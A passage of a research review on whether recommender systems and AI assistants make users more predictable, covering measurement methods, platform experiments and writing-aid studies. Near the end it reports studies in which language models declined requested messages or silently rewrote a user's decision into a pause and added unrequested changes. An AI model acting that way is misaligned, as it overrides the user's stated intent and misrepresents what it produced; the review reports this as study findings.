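Post-periods and daily groups take extra planning, so Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose an estimate that works with an ordinary two-group experiment at Microsoft. Write T₁ and C₁ for the average result in the treatment and control groups during the first time window, and Tₜ and Cₜ for the averages in a later one. Then

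user learning = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

As in the frozen-model comparison, subtracting the control group's change leaves the growth or decline of the treatment's effect.

In one experiment, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com homepage with one that opened a mail app. Clicks rose by 28 per cent, which looked like a success, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected, and stopped once they had learned what it did. The estimator detected this decline. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying people.

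Another test had about 300,000 users in each group. After an update, a Microsoft application opened on a special page for the treatment group. Over the first three days, that group viewed the regular page 5 per cent less than the control group did. By the third week, the difference was 1.2 per cent and no longer statistically significant. Measuring only the first few days would have overestimated the lasting effect.

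The estimator is also more precise than a staggered design, in which groups start the treatment one after another, because it needs fewer groups of users. In a simulated 14-day experiment, the standard error for the size of the initial effect was 0.049 with the estimator and 0.105 with the staggered design.

The estimator's weakness is that it counts any other change in the treatment's effect over time as user learning. If a new feature matters more at weekends, for instance, the estimate will depend on which days the windows cover. Sadeghi and colleagues say that large distortions of this kind are rare in practice, but such distortions would be normal for an adaptive recommender, because the treatment itself changes as the system learns. In the video example, the estimator gives (55 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 13 points, the whole gap, when applied to accuracy inside the app. It gives (43 − 40)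 − (41 − 40) = 2 points when applied to the probe choices. The formula is useful for measuring predictability only if the scores come from menus that the recommender doesn't control.

### CheckerBoard detection

CheckerBoard detection, a method by Gower-Winter and colleagues, tests more broadly whether a model's predictions are changing the data at all. It replaces the predictions with an arbitrary pattern that keeps reversing, then checks whether the data follow the reversals.

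Suppose each visitor to a video app wants either sport or films, and the app predicts which from the time of day. Suppose too that a correct prediction makes similar visits more common, because satisfied people come back at the same hour. The test has three stages:

1. For 1,000 visits, the app ignores its model and predicts sport in the morning and films in the evening. For the next 1,000 it predicts the opposite, and it goes on swapping.
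2. Within each block, researchers compare the first 100 visits with the last 100. They calculate how much more common the correctly predicted kinds of visit have become, and do the same for the wrongly predicted kinds.
3. They collect these changes from all the blocks and apply a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. If the correctly predicted kinds grew significantly more, the predictions are probably fulfilling themselves.

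A rising interest in sport wouldn't normally produce a positive result, because sport fans are on the correctly predicted side in one block and on the other side in the next. The method can fail if a change coincides with the blocks, for example if a group of visitors moves from mornings to evenings before the labels swap.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 100,000 cases in each run and 50 runs for each setting. When predictions had no influence, the method raised an alarm in 0 to 20 per cent of runs, although its nominal false alarm rate was 1 per cent. Most of these alarms concerned only one of the two classes, so requiring an alarm for both could avoid many of them. Weak influence was hard to detect. When only one class responded to predictions, the alarm rate was 10 per cent both without influence and with the weakest influence they tried, and 72 per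 cent when the influence was ten times stronger.

The method also works less well as fewer cases follow the pattern. When a model that guessed at random handled the other cases, its share could reach 75 per cent before detection dropped significantly. With a model that had its own effect on the data, detection had already dropped noticeably at 25 per cent. Such a model soon pushes the data into a stable state, after which there is no further change to detect. The data from a recommender that has run for years may already be in that state, so the best time for the test is soon after launch.

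No real datasets with known feedback existed, so the researchers added artificial feedback to existing data. They detected it almost every time in data on drinking water and loans, except at the weakest setting. But they never detected it for both classes in data on credit card fraud, where only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent. Clicks are also rare in most feeds, which could cause the same difficulty.

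In the simulations, a standard detector that looks for an increase in a model's errors never raised an alarm, because the feedback made the model's predictions more accurate. A company that only watches for falling accuracy could therefore miss that its users are becoming more predictable.

A more basic limitation for Russell's question is that CheckerBoard detection cannot distinguish a change in individuals from a change in the mix of visits. In the video example, the mix changed because satisfied people came back more often, but nobody's tastes changed. To detect a change in individuals, researchers would have to follow the same people and score their probe choices.

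Arbitrary predictions also leave users worse off. If half the visitors want sport at any hour, the pattern will be wrong for 50,000 of 100,000 visits. A model with 80 per cent accuracy would have been wrong for 20,000, so the test causes 30,000 additional bad recommendations. On a video app, these would mostly annoy people, though they may drive some away and distort the results. It would be much worse for a lender to refuse people who would have repaid, or for an assistant to give a beginner instructions meant for an expert. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that researchers will need another method where deliberate errors are unethical or impractical.

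### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how far a company could steer its users if it tried:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over all users u in U

Here F is the set of actions open to the company, such as deploying a different ranking model. The data about a user are z(u) under the present system and would be z_f(u) if the company took action f. "Dist" is a chosen measure of the distance between the two, and E averages over chance. "Sup" means the largest value over all actions in F, so P is the average change that the most powerful action would cause. The average change caused by any one action that researchers can test is a lower limit for P.

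One example uses an earlier study of search advertising, which found that an ad gets 0.0048 more clicks per impression in the first slot than in the second. This is a 21 per cent increase over the second slot's average click rate of 0.0233. A search engine that can swap the two ads therefore has a performative power of at least 0.0048 over clicks.

This power to steer is not evidence that people are becoming more predictable. In the advertising example, moving the ad to the better slot raises the click rate from about 2.3 to 2.8 per cent, which makes each click slightly harder to forecast, with uncertainty rising from 0.16 to 0.18 bits. The effect would also disappear if the search engine moved the ad back, because the users themselves have not changed. Researchers could make P measure lasting change by defining z(u) as a person's probe choices after a year with the system, but a change towards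 erratic choices would still count the same as a change towards regular ones.

A company's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain by changing its users. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on existing data has a loss at most 4LP higher than the best model that accounts for its own influence. Here L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. If P were close to zero, a company would gain little by making people more predictable. However, experiments usually provide only a lower bound on P, so they can show that a company has a lot of power but not that it has little.

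### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in a model's accuracy from 40 to 41 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists, and use the conventional 5 per cent significance level. With p₁ and p₂ for the two accuracies, the number of independent choices they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

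The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The result is about 38,000 choices per group.

Choices by the same person aren't independent, because some people are easier to predict than others. If the correlation between two of a person's results is 0.05 and each person makes 100 choices, the required number of choices grows by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

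Each group would need about 225,000 choices, or 2,250 users. An experiment comparing an adaptive app, a fixed app and no app would therefore need about 6,750 people.

Collecting more choices from each person reduces the number of users needed, but only up to a point. With 20 choices each, the researchers would need about 3,700 users per group, and with 1,000 choices each they would still need about 1,900. Smaller effects require many more users. Detecting a half-point rise in accuracy would take about 9,000 users per group with 100 choices each. If a fifth of the no-app group used the app anyway, the researchers would need about 3,500 users per group to detect an effect that would otherwise be one point.

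Testing people before the experiment can greatly reduce the number of users needed. If each person's predictability would otherwise stay the same, subtracting their starting score removes the stable differences between people, and about 720 users per group would be enough to detect the one-point effect. Researchers would need to recruit more than that, because people also change for other reasons and some will drop out.

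### Who can run these experiments

Companies that run large services can easily find this many people. According to Sadeghi and colleagues, Microsoft typically runs more than a thousand online experiments a month. Some companies, including Netflix, also keep a holdback, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older or simpler version for comparison. To measure induced predictability, a company would mainly need to add probe choices and keep the groups in place for longer.

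Companies' logs may already contain some of the necessary randomness. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that recommenders and chatbots typically select content partly at random. If a system shows one of two similar users a cooking video by chance, analysts can compare what the two do next without running a new experiment. This works better for immediate effects than for slow ones, because over a year thousands of small random differences largely cancel out and two similar users end up with much the same feed.

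Outside researchers have far less access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how closed platforms prevent them from changing the system, seeing what it showed people and knowing how it works. On rare occasions platforms have let academics run experiments, as Meta did on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, but the company chooses its partners.

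A browser extension lets researchers change what people see without the platform's help. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built one that randomly rearranged search results in the background to imitate updates to the search algorithm, and they measured performative power from tens of thousands of clicks. An extension could also replace a site's recommendations with a fixed list for half the participants, or deliver probe choices. But it can't change the service's phone app, where participants may still see the ordinary feed. The site also keeps learning from participants' clicks.

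Open platforms such as the social network Bluesky give researchers more control. Researchers can build their own apps, recommendation systems and moderation services for Bluesky and test them on people who use it in everyday life. They could randomly assign volunteers to an adaptive or a fixed feed, record all the posts each person was offered, and later move everyone to the same feed. However, participants could still read other feeds, and posts that one group shares may reach the other. Bluesky users who volunteer for experiments may also differ from the typical user of a large commercial platform.

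Tests of induced predictability raise a consent problem because they might keep people for months on a system that the researchers suspect of narrowing their tastes. Facebook once altered users' news feeds to see whether more positive or negative posts would affect their moods. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* recounts that the study prompted widespread ethical and legal criticism of platform experiments. Researchers can ask participants to agree to random assignment without revealing the expected result, and let them leave at any time.

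AI assistants are easier for outsiders to study because researchers can build a chatbot on an existing model and control its instructions. They could randomly assign people to a version that remembers and adapts to each user or to one that starts fresh in every conversation. Later, they could give everyone the same probe choices without the chatbot. With 1,500 people in each group and 100 probe choices per person, they could detect a difference in prediction accuracy of about 1.2 percentage points, or a smaller one if they also tested everyone at the start.

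## What has been found among users of recommender systems?

No published study seems to have tracked how well a model predicts the same people's held-out choices over time, both with a recommender and with something else for comparison. Researchers have instead measured how much people watch and how varied and popular their choices are. The best of this evidence comes from randomized experiments at Netflix and Spotify, but even those can't show whether the users themselves became more predictable.

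### A two-month holdback at Netflix

The largest experiment covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days, from February to April 2025. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared a control group, which kept the existing recommender, with a treatment group, which got every improvement to personalization that Netflix released during the test. All of the researchers worked at Netflix during the project. Both groups had personalized recommendations, so the comparison measures the effect of two months of improvements rather than the effect of personalization as a whole.

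The researchers sorted titles by number of plays and called the top 5 per cent superstars, the bottom half the long tail and everything between them the middle tail. In the treatment group, superstars made up a smaller share of the average user's plays and the middle tail made up a larger share, while the long tail's share hardly changed. Across all users, the concentration of plays, measured by the sum of squared shares, fell by 1.2 per cent.

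Plays per user rose by 0.62 per cent and distinct titles per user by 1.2 per cent, so people watched a slightly wider range of titles. Their choices would probably have been a little harder to predict from the titles' popularity alone, because they had moved away from the biggest hits.

The closest measure to a prediction score in the Netflix data is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a title 1 if someone plays it from the first row of the homepage, 1/2 from the second row and 1/4 from the fourth. The average rose by 0.1 per cent, so people found what they played very slightly higher up the page. But the two groups were choosing from different homepages, and people tend to play what is near the top. The score could rise because the recommender modelled its users' tastes more accurately or arranged the page better, even if the users had not changed.

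Aridor and colleagues explain their results with a model in which viewers' tastes stay fixed and the recommender gets better at finding titles that suit them. The results fit this model but don't rule out that tastes also changed. The weekly effects on viewing were stable or growing. Growth can be a sign that users are changing, but Netflix was also releasing improvements throughout the test. Giving both groups the same homepage for a period after the test would have helped to distinguish changes in users from the effects of those improvements.

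### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that compared personalized podcast recommendations with popularity lists. Spotify ran it in April and May 2019 on 852,937 premium users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country. Neither list changed during the two-week experiment. Four of the six researchers worked at Spotify.

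Personalization increased podcast streams by 29 per cent. Among people who played at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they listened to, such as comedy or true crime, was 11.5 per cent (about 0.1 bits) lower in the treatment group. Personalization also made listeners differ more from one another, raising a measure of variety across users by 6 per cent.

This result measures the topic entropy of individual people, so it is closer to a measurement of predictability than anything in the Netflix experiment. The listeners in the two groups were not quite comparable, because personalization had drawn in people who would otherwise have played nothing. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever group they were in, and again found a fall of about 0.1 bits.

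It is less clear that this fall reflects people's choices. The listeners whom personalization drew in played only about 1.5 podcasts on average. When a podcast had several category tags, the researchers split its streams evenly between them. Playing a single podcast therefore gives a listener an entropy of 1 bit if it is tagged "comedy" and "true crime", but zero if it is tagged only "comedy". Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer tags.

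Holtz and colleagues also looked at podcasts that people started from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as the search page. Streams there rose by 10 per cent, and the entropy among people who used those parts was 3.3 per cent lower. They take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. But these listeners may have found new shows without acquiring new tastes, like the viewer in Freitas-Groff's argument who discovers a YouTube channel.

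Results from other field experiments differ in the direction of the effect. Holtz and colleagues discuss two. In one, personalization on a news site narrowed the range of what each person read, even in the sections without personalization. In the other, adding a recommender to an online shop left the variety of each customer's purchases unchanged or slightly higher. Results may differ partly because the experiments used different baselines. Spotify's control group saw a list of hits from many categories, whereas Netflix's control group already had a personalized page.

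### When the recommender carries the effect

A difference between two groups can continue after an experiment has ended because the recommender has changed, not the people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes such a case. A large short-video platform wanted to reduce late-night use, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. In the randomly chosen group that got the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

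Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. The campaign produced new data on how these people responded, and the recommender then showed them more similar content. As evidence, Luo and colleagues cite platform logs in which the mix of videos in people's feeds shifted.

The experiment measured use, so it has no direct bearing on predictability. But it shows that the options a system offers can easily have a lasting effect on users' behaviour.

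### Netflix with simpler recommenders

A second Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), estimates what would happen if the company replaced its recommender with a simpler one. The researchers fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. In the model, recommending a title adds to its appeal. The researchers then simulated three alternatives to the existing recommender.

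| Replacement | Change in engagement | Overall diversity of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% | Minimal gain |
| Popularity list | −12% | Large fall |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | Large fall |

These results come from a simulation, not from giving people random recommendations. The researchers checked the model against a randomized experiment that made some kinds of title more or less prominent. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did. That is good evidence about immediate choices, but not about how tastes would develop over years with a random homepage. Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

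Netflix's recommender could be narrowing viewers' tastes even though random recommendations increased diversity only slightly in the simulation. The model learned the simulated viewers' tastes from people who had been using the recommender all along. If it had narrowed those people's tastes, the simulated viewers would probably choose narrowly even from a random page.

The study also splits into three parts the difference in viewing between people who are recommended a title and average viewers who aren't. About 51 per cent arises because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42 per cent arises because recommendations have a larger effect on the viewers Netflix targets, and only 7 per cent is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. This supports Freitas-Groff's argument that recommenders gain a great deal from finding what people already want.

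However, the calculation takes people's tastes as given. If two years of recommendations had taught someone to love crime dramas, the calculation would count her as someone who was likely to watch them anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues let preferences depend on past viewing, but say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the effect of past choices from lasting differences between people. Testing Russell's claim requires that separation, which Heckman's urns illustrate.

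### MovieLens and Taobao

Observational studies cover longer periods, but users decide for themselves how much to rely on recommendations. The best known is *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen et al., 2014), a study of the film site MovieLens. It reports that each user's films became more alike over time, but less so among people who followed recommendations. The recommendations also narrowed slightly, and people who followed them gave films higher ratings. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because MovieLens is non-commercial and its recommender was much simpler than current ones.

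Nguyen interprets the result to mean that tastes naturally narrow as they develop and that recommendations can slow this narrowing. The comparison left out everyone who followed the site's recommendations in some, but fewer than half, of their rating blocks.

On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, people who followed recommendations seem to have changed in the other direction. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an analysis of click, purchase and browsing logs there, which found that these users formed clusters with similar clicking behaviour and that the clusters grew stronger over time. Many recommenders forecast a person's choices from those of similar people, so tighter clusters should make users easier to predict. But clicks can also converge while tastes stay the same, as they did in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues.

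### Barrier-to-Exit on Amazon

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, set out to test a claim close to Russell's, that companies gain by making it harder for users to change their preferences, because settled users are easier to predict. He used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which other researchers had introduced in 2019. It is meant to capture how much effort someone must make to show a recommender that their preferences have changed. For one reader and one category of book, it works like this:

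1. For each period, multiply each of the reader's ratings by how well that book fits the category, and add up the results. This is the reader's score for the category.
2. Take the average of the recent scores. Set an upper threshold two standard deviations above it and a lower threshold two standard deviations below.
3. Find a stretch in which the reader's score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. This counts as a change of preference.
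4. Add up the scores in between. The sum is the Barrier-to-Exit.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a reader's thresholds for thrillers stay fixed at 8 and 2. If her scores are 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1, her barrier is 6 + 5 + 3 = 14. If she had lost interest faster, with scores of 9, 4 and 1, her barrier would have been 4.

The barrier grew by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over the 20 years. This estimate adjusts for how many ratings people gave and for fixed differences between users and between categories.

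The measure can be calculated only for people who made this kind of change. The data contained about 51 million ratings by 15 million users. Rystrøm kept the users with more than 20 ratings, about 350,000 people, and only 50,626 of these had a Barrier-to-Exit, or roughly one in 300 of the original users. They were unusually active, so they may not be typical of Amazon's customers. The selection is also a problem for testing the claim, because any readers Amazon had made so predictable that they never lost interest in thrillers would be missing from the results.

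The growth could have causes other than the recommender, and Rystrøm says his study doesn't provide a "smoking gun". Since the barrier is a sum of ratings, it would rise if people simply gave higher ratings. The long-term trend is uncertain because the data include few observations from Amazon's early years. Ratings are also a poor record of the recommender's inputs, because it probably relied more on purchases and browsing. The study had no comparison group of readers who bought their books elsewhere.

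Even a reliable increase in Barrier-to-Exit wouldn't necessarily mean that people had become more predictable. A reader who loses interest in thrillers gradually has a higher barrier than one who loses interest suddenly, but her next rating may be just as hard to forecast.

### A simulated feedback loop

Simulations can follow the same users with and without recommendations, which none of these observational studies could do. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* describes a simulation that began with real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and then covered two years of choices. It used eight different recommenders, which kept learning from the simulated choices.

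Each time a simulated user chose an item, they picked from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. The researchers tried five adoption rates, from zero to 100 per cent. They measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It is zero if a person has consumed all the items in their history equally often, and approaches 1 if nearly all their consumption goes to one of many items. A higher value means less diversity.

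At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had clearly more diverse histories, whichever recommender they used. Among Amazon shoppers, the differences were smaller and depended on the recommender. But individual diversity fell over time in both datasets, with every recommender and at every adoption rate.

Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. Suppose that users who ignore recommendations go from a Gini coefficient of 0.4 to 0.6, and users who always follow them go from 0.3 to 0.5. Both groups have become less diverse, but the second group is still more diverse than the first. In the simulation, the adoption rate mainly affected how diverse users' choices were at the start, and had little effect on how fast that diversity fell. The MovieLens study found a similar pattern.

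The paper calls the apparent gain in diversity illusory because it disappears when one follows users over time, but that seems too strong. Diversity also fell among simulated users who took no recommendations, so the recommender can't have been the main cause. If those users are the baseline, the recommender's effect is the difference between the groups, and on Last.fm it made users' consumption more diverse.

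The simulation's assumptions may also explain much of the fall over time, because they favour repetition from the start. When users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they considered were those they had already consumed most often, and another 40 per cent were the most popular items overall.

The measure itself may add to the effect, because the Gini coefficient tends to rise as a history gets longer. If a listener always gives 70 per cent of his plays to one artist, 20 per cent to a second and 10 per cent to a third, his coefficient can't be higher than 0.17 after three plays, whichever artists he picked. After 100 plays it will be about 0.4, though his habits haven't changed.

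The Gini coefficient doesn't measure predictability either. It is zero both for someone who has only ever played one artist, who is perfectly predictable, and for someone who divides their time equally among 50, who may be very hard to predict. The researchers tested how accurately their recommenders predicted held-out choices, but only on the real data from before the simulation began. Repeating that test every simulated month would have shown whether the users were becoming easier to predict.

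### Studies that scored predictions

A few researchers have measured how well they could predict what real users of recommenders would do. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) combined a study of 68 TikTok users with donated viewing histories covering 2.65 million videos. An AI model summarized each video, which let the researchers predict with 70 per cent accuracy whether someone would watch more than a tenth of it. On any given day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but those topics changed often. The researchers found no sign that users' interests settled down, and people rated sessions more highly when the topics varied.

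The accuracy figure measures predictability, but it covers only one period and includes no comparison with people who used a different feed. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people generally watch more than a tenth of a video. The findings about topics suggest that a TikTok user may be fairly easy to forecast within a day but much harder months ahead.

The frozen model of Spotify listeners and the yearly models of MovieLens users generally became less accurate over several years, but neither study had a comparison group. Xu and colleagues wrote in *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) that "only a tiny amount of work" had examined the predictability of recommender systems.

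The existing results are compatible with users becoming more predictable, less predictable or neither. Netflix's viewers watched more distinct titles, but they could still have become easier to forecast if they settled into a regular order or came to like the same things as other viewers. Spotify's listeners had lower entropy, but their choices might have been as varied as the control group's if both had seen the same shelf. Both experiments may also have been too short for a slow change in users to be noticeable. Netflix's lasted two months and Spotify's two weeks, while the typical gym member took about seven months to form a habit.

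## What has been found among users of AI assistants?

Writing aids can make people's text more predictable while they use them. It is much less clear whether this lasts, because few experiments test people again without the AI. Other studies cover more people, but they record choices an AI agent made for someone, or messages people wrote to a chatbot.

### Predictive text

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, scored predictability directly. They asked 109 people to each caption 12 photographs, using a phone keyboard the researchers had designed. The keyboard always showed three next-word suggestions for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed them for the remaining four only when its language model's confidence was high.

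A word counted as predictable if it was among the model's three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. The researchers applied this rule to all 1,308 captions, including those people wrote without seeing suggestions. The score is therefore the accuracy of a fixed model with three guesses per word.

With suggestions always visible, 61 per cent of the words were predictable, compared with 55 per cent when the keyboard showed none. The average caption had about as many predictable words either way (8.3 and 7.9), but fewer unpredictable ones with suggestions (5.6 against 6.7). Some writers may have replaced an unusual word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man". Others may have skipped a word, as when someone about to type "green tennis court" sees the suggestion "tennis" and leaves out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69 per cent contained at least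 one place where the keyboard could have prompted such a skip.

The model was trained on captions of similar photographs, so its suggestions probably fitted the task better than an ordinary keyboard's would. Arnold and colleagues do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this kind or size.

The same people wrote both kinds of caption in a session of about half an hour, so the difference came from what was on the screen. That difference doesn't count as induced predictability, because the system was prompting people while they chose their words. Someone who has used such a keyboard for years might also write more predictably with the suggestions turned off, but this experiment didn't test that.

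### Texts that resemble one another

Studies of newer writing aids often measure how alike different people's texts are. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared essays by Indian and American participants. With AI suggestions, the essays within each group became more alike.

This effect may depend on how varied the AI's suggestions are. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, stories were more alike when the writers could get ideas from an AI. The estimated increases in similarity were 0.87 and 0.72 points, on a scale where unaided stories scored about 90. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a modified version of the experiment in which the ideas came from a range of AI personas. Similarity did not rise significantly, and the corresponding estimates were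 decreases of 0.49 and 0.36 points. These estimates are less precise because the new experiment had only 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original, but they don't suggest that AI help always makes stories more alike.

These studies measured homogenization, so they don't show whether each writer became easier to predict from his or her own past work.

### After the AI is gone

To detect a change in people, researchers have to test them without the AI, as Google did in its post-periods. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested 460 people this way. They listed creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe, with two minutes for each object. For the first three objects, some people worked alone, some saw seven uses generated by GPT-4o, and some saw seven strategies for thinking of uses. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute and worked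 on a fourth object without help.

On the fourth object, each person's own ideas were more alike and less original among those who had seen strategies than among those who had always worked alone. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ detectably from the unaided group on either measure. They may not have relied on the AI much, because the ideas they submitted were less original than the AI's even when its ideas were on the screen.

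So one kind of help left individuals with a narrower range of ideas after it stopped. But the researchers measured that range by embedding distance, which has no fixed relation to predictability. The gap after the help was also only a minute, so people may still have been applying the strategies they had just read, and might not have done so a week later.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave 640 people word puzzles with a single right answer. For example, the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" is "book". People who had received hints from the AI in earlier rounds scored 10.6 percentage points lower when they later worked alone than people who had never had help. A forecaster who always predicted the right answer would have been wrong about them more often, so by that measure the hints made people less predictable.

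In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students for longer. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first day. For the next five days, 31 students used it for creative tasks while the other 30 continued without it. All of them worked without it on the seventh day and again about a month later.

The ChatGPT group produced better ideas while using it, but this advantage largely disappeared once they lost access. The increased similarity between their ideas lasted longer. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity on the first day, before the group used ChatGPT, was 0.35 in that group and 0.36 in the control group. In the final test, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the control group.

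This result is more convincing after a month than it would be after one minute. However, the sample is small and the final test used only one object, a sponge, so a few students with the same idea could account for much of the gap. Similarity also depends heavily on the task. In the control group alone, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 over the middle five days.

Even if the effect is real, it is again homogenization. The researchers could have measured predictability by giving a fixed language model each student's first-day answers and scoring how well it forecast that student's later unaided answers.

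### Agents that choose for people

AI agents can now pick a film, order groceries or book a restaurant without the user approving each step. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested how such agents' choices differ from people's own. Their first study used data collected between 2007 and 2012 on about 110,000 Facebook pages that 1,000 American users had followed.

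For each user, the researchers drew 100 of these pages at random and arranged them in 50 pairs. GPT-4o then chose one page from each pair, both as a generic agent with no information about the user and as a personalized agent given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile based on their status updates.

The baseline was a random pick from each pair. Since the user had followed both pages, this gives a random sample of their real past choices, but it doesn't show which page they would have picked if they had to choose. Suppose 60 per cent of a man's pages are about music and 40 per cent are about sport, and he slightly prefers music. Random picks will be 60 per cent music, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. If he chooses for himself and always takes music when a pair contains both, his picks will be 84 per cent music, with an entropy of 0.63 bits. Any consistent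 chooser, whether human or machine, can therefore look narrow compared with this baseline.

The second study avoided this problem by comparing the agents' choices with people's actual choices. On mock websites, 348 participants picked 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues: 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. A generic agent and a personalized agent then chose the same number of items for each person. The personalized agent worked from a summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages.

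The table shows differences from the human baseline in standard deviations, so −0.2 is a small fall and −2 is a very large one. Topical diversity is the entropy of the categories, scaled to a maximum of 1. Psychological diversity is how much the typical personalities of the pages' followers vary in the first study, and the average embedding distance between items in the second.

| | Generic agent, Facebook pages | Personalized agent, Facebook pages | Generic agent, catalogues | Personalized agent, catalogues |
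|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

In both studies, the personalized agent's choices were more distinctive but less diverse than the generic agent's. The comparison with people differed between the studies. In the second, the generic agent chose more varied items than people chose for themselves, and the personalized agent chose less popular ones. Its only significant narrowing was the fall of 0.18 in psychological diversity. The larger fall in topical diversity on Facebook may therefore be partly due to the random baseline, although the tasks and models also differed.

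The agent's choices were narrower when it picked items one at a time than when it picked them all together. They were also narrower when it knew the person's previous choices in the same catalogue. When ChatGPT only sorted the catalogue and people chose for themselves, the variety of their choices hardly changed.

### Whose choice is it?

Matz and colleagues measured agents' choices but not people's later choices. Their results show how a purchase record might change if people let an agent decide, but they can't show that using an agent changes anyone's taste.

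Suppose a man used to order dinner every Friday from one of five restaurants, picked at random. His agent now orders from the same one every week. The delivery company can forecast the orders perfectly, so its log loss has dropped from 2.32 bits to zero. But the company has become better at predicting the agent, not the man, because he would be as hard to predict as ever if the agent broke down and he went back to picking at random.

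This difference matters for Russell's claim, though it may not matter to a company planning its deliveries. To test the claim, researchers would have to turn the agent off and give the man probe choices. He might have changed, since a year of the same dinner could become a habit or make him forget what the other restaurants serve. He might also have become harder to predict, because the record of his own choices stopped when the agent took over, so any prediction would rely on year-old data.

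People can also reject an agent's choices, and whether they do is their own decision. A rise in acceptance could mean that the agent has learned what they want, that their tastes have moved towards its choices, or that they have stopped checking.

### When an assistant holds on to the past

An assistant that remembers its user may keep acting on an old preference after the user states a new one. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six language models for this. Each model discussed a staffing decision with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then asked for a message that went against the position he had been leaning towards.

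The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation was the reason they sometimes didn't write the message. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained unrequested changes, such as an added apology.

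In another test, a simulated founder discussed taking a company public, decided against it and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 45 cases the model didn't provide the email, and in 36 it wrote one that turned the decision into a pause or a delay.

Yang then studied how people react to such behaviour, using 360 participants and an assistant with scripted replies. In a fictional scenario, participants invested in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter urging others to support it. After the main investor pulled out most of his money, participants chose to withdraw theirs and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant wrote that letter for 60 people, but for another 60 it wrote one that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Participants could send the letter, ask for changes or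 hold it back.

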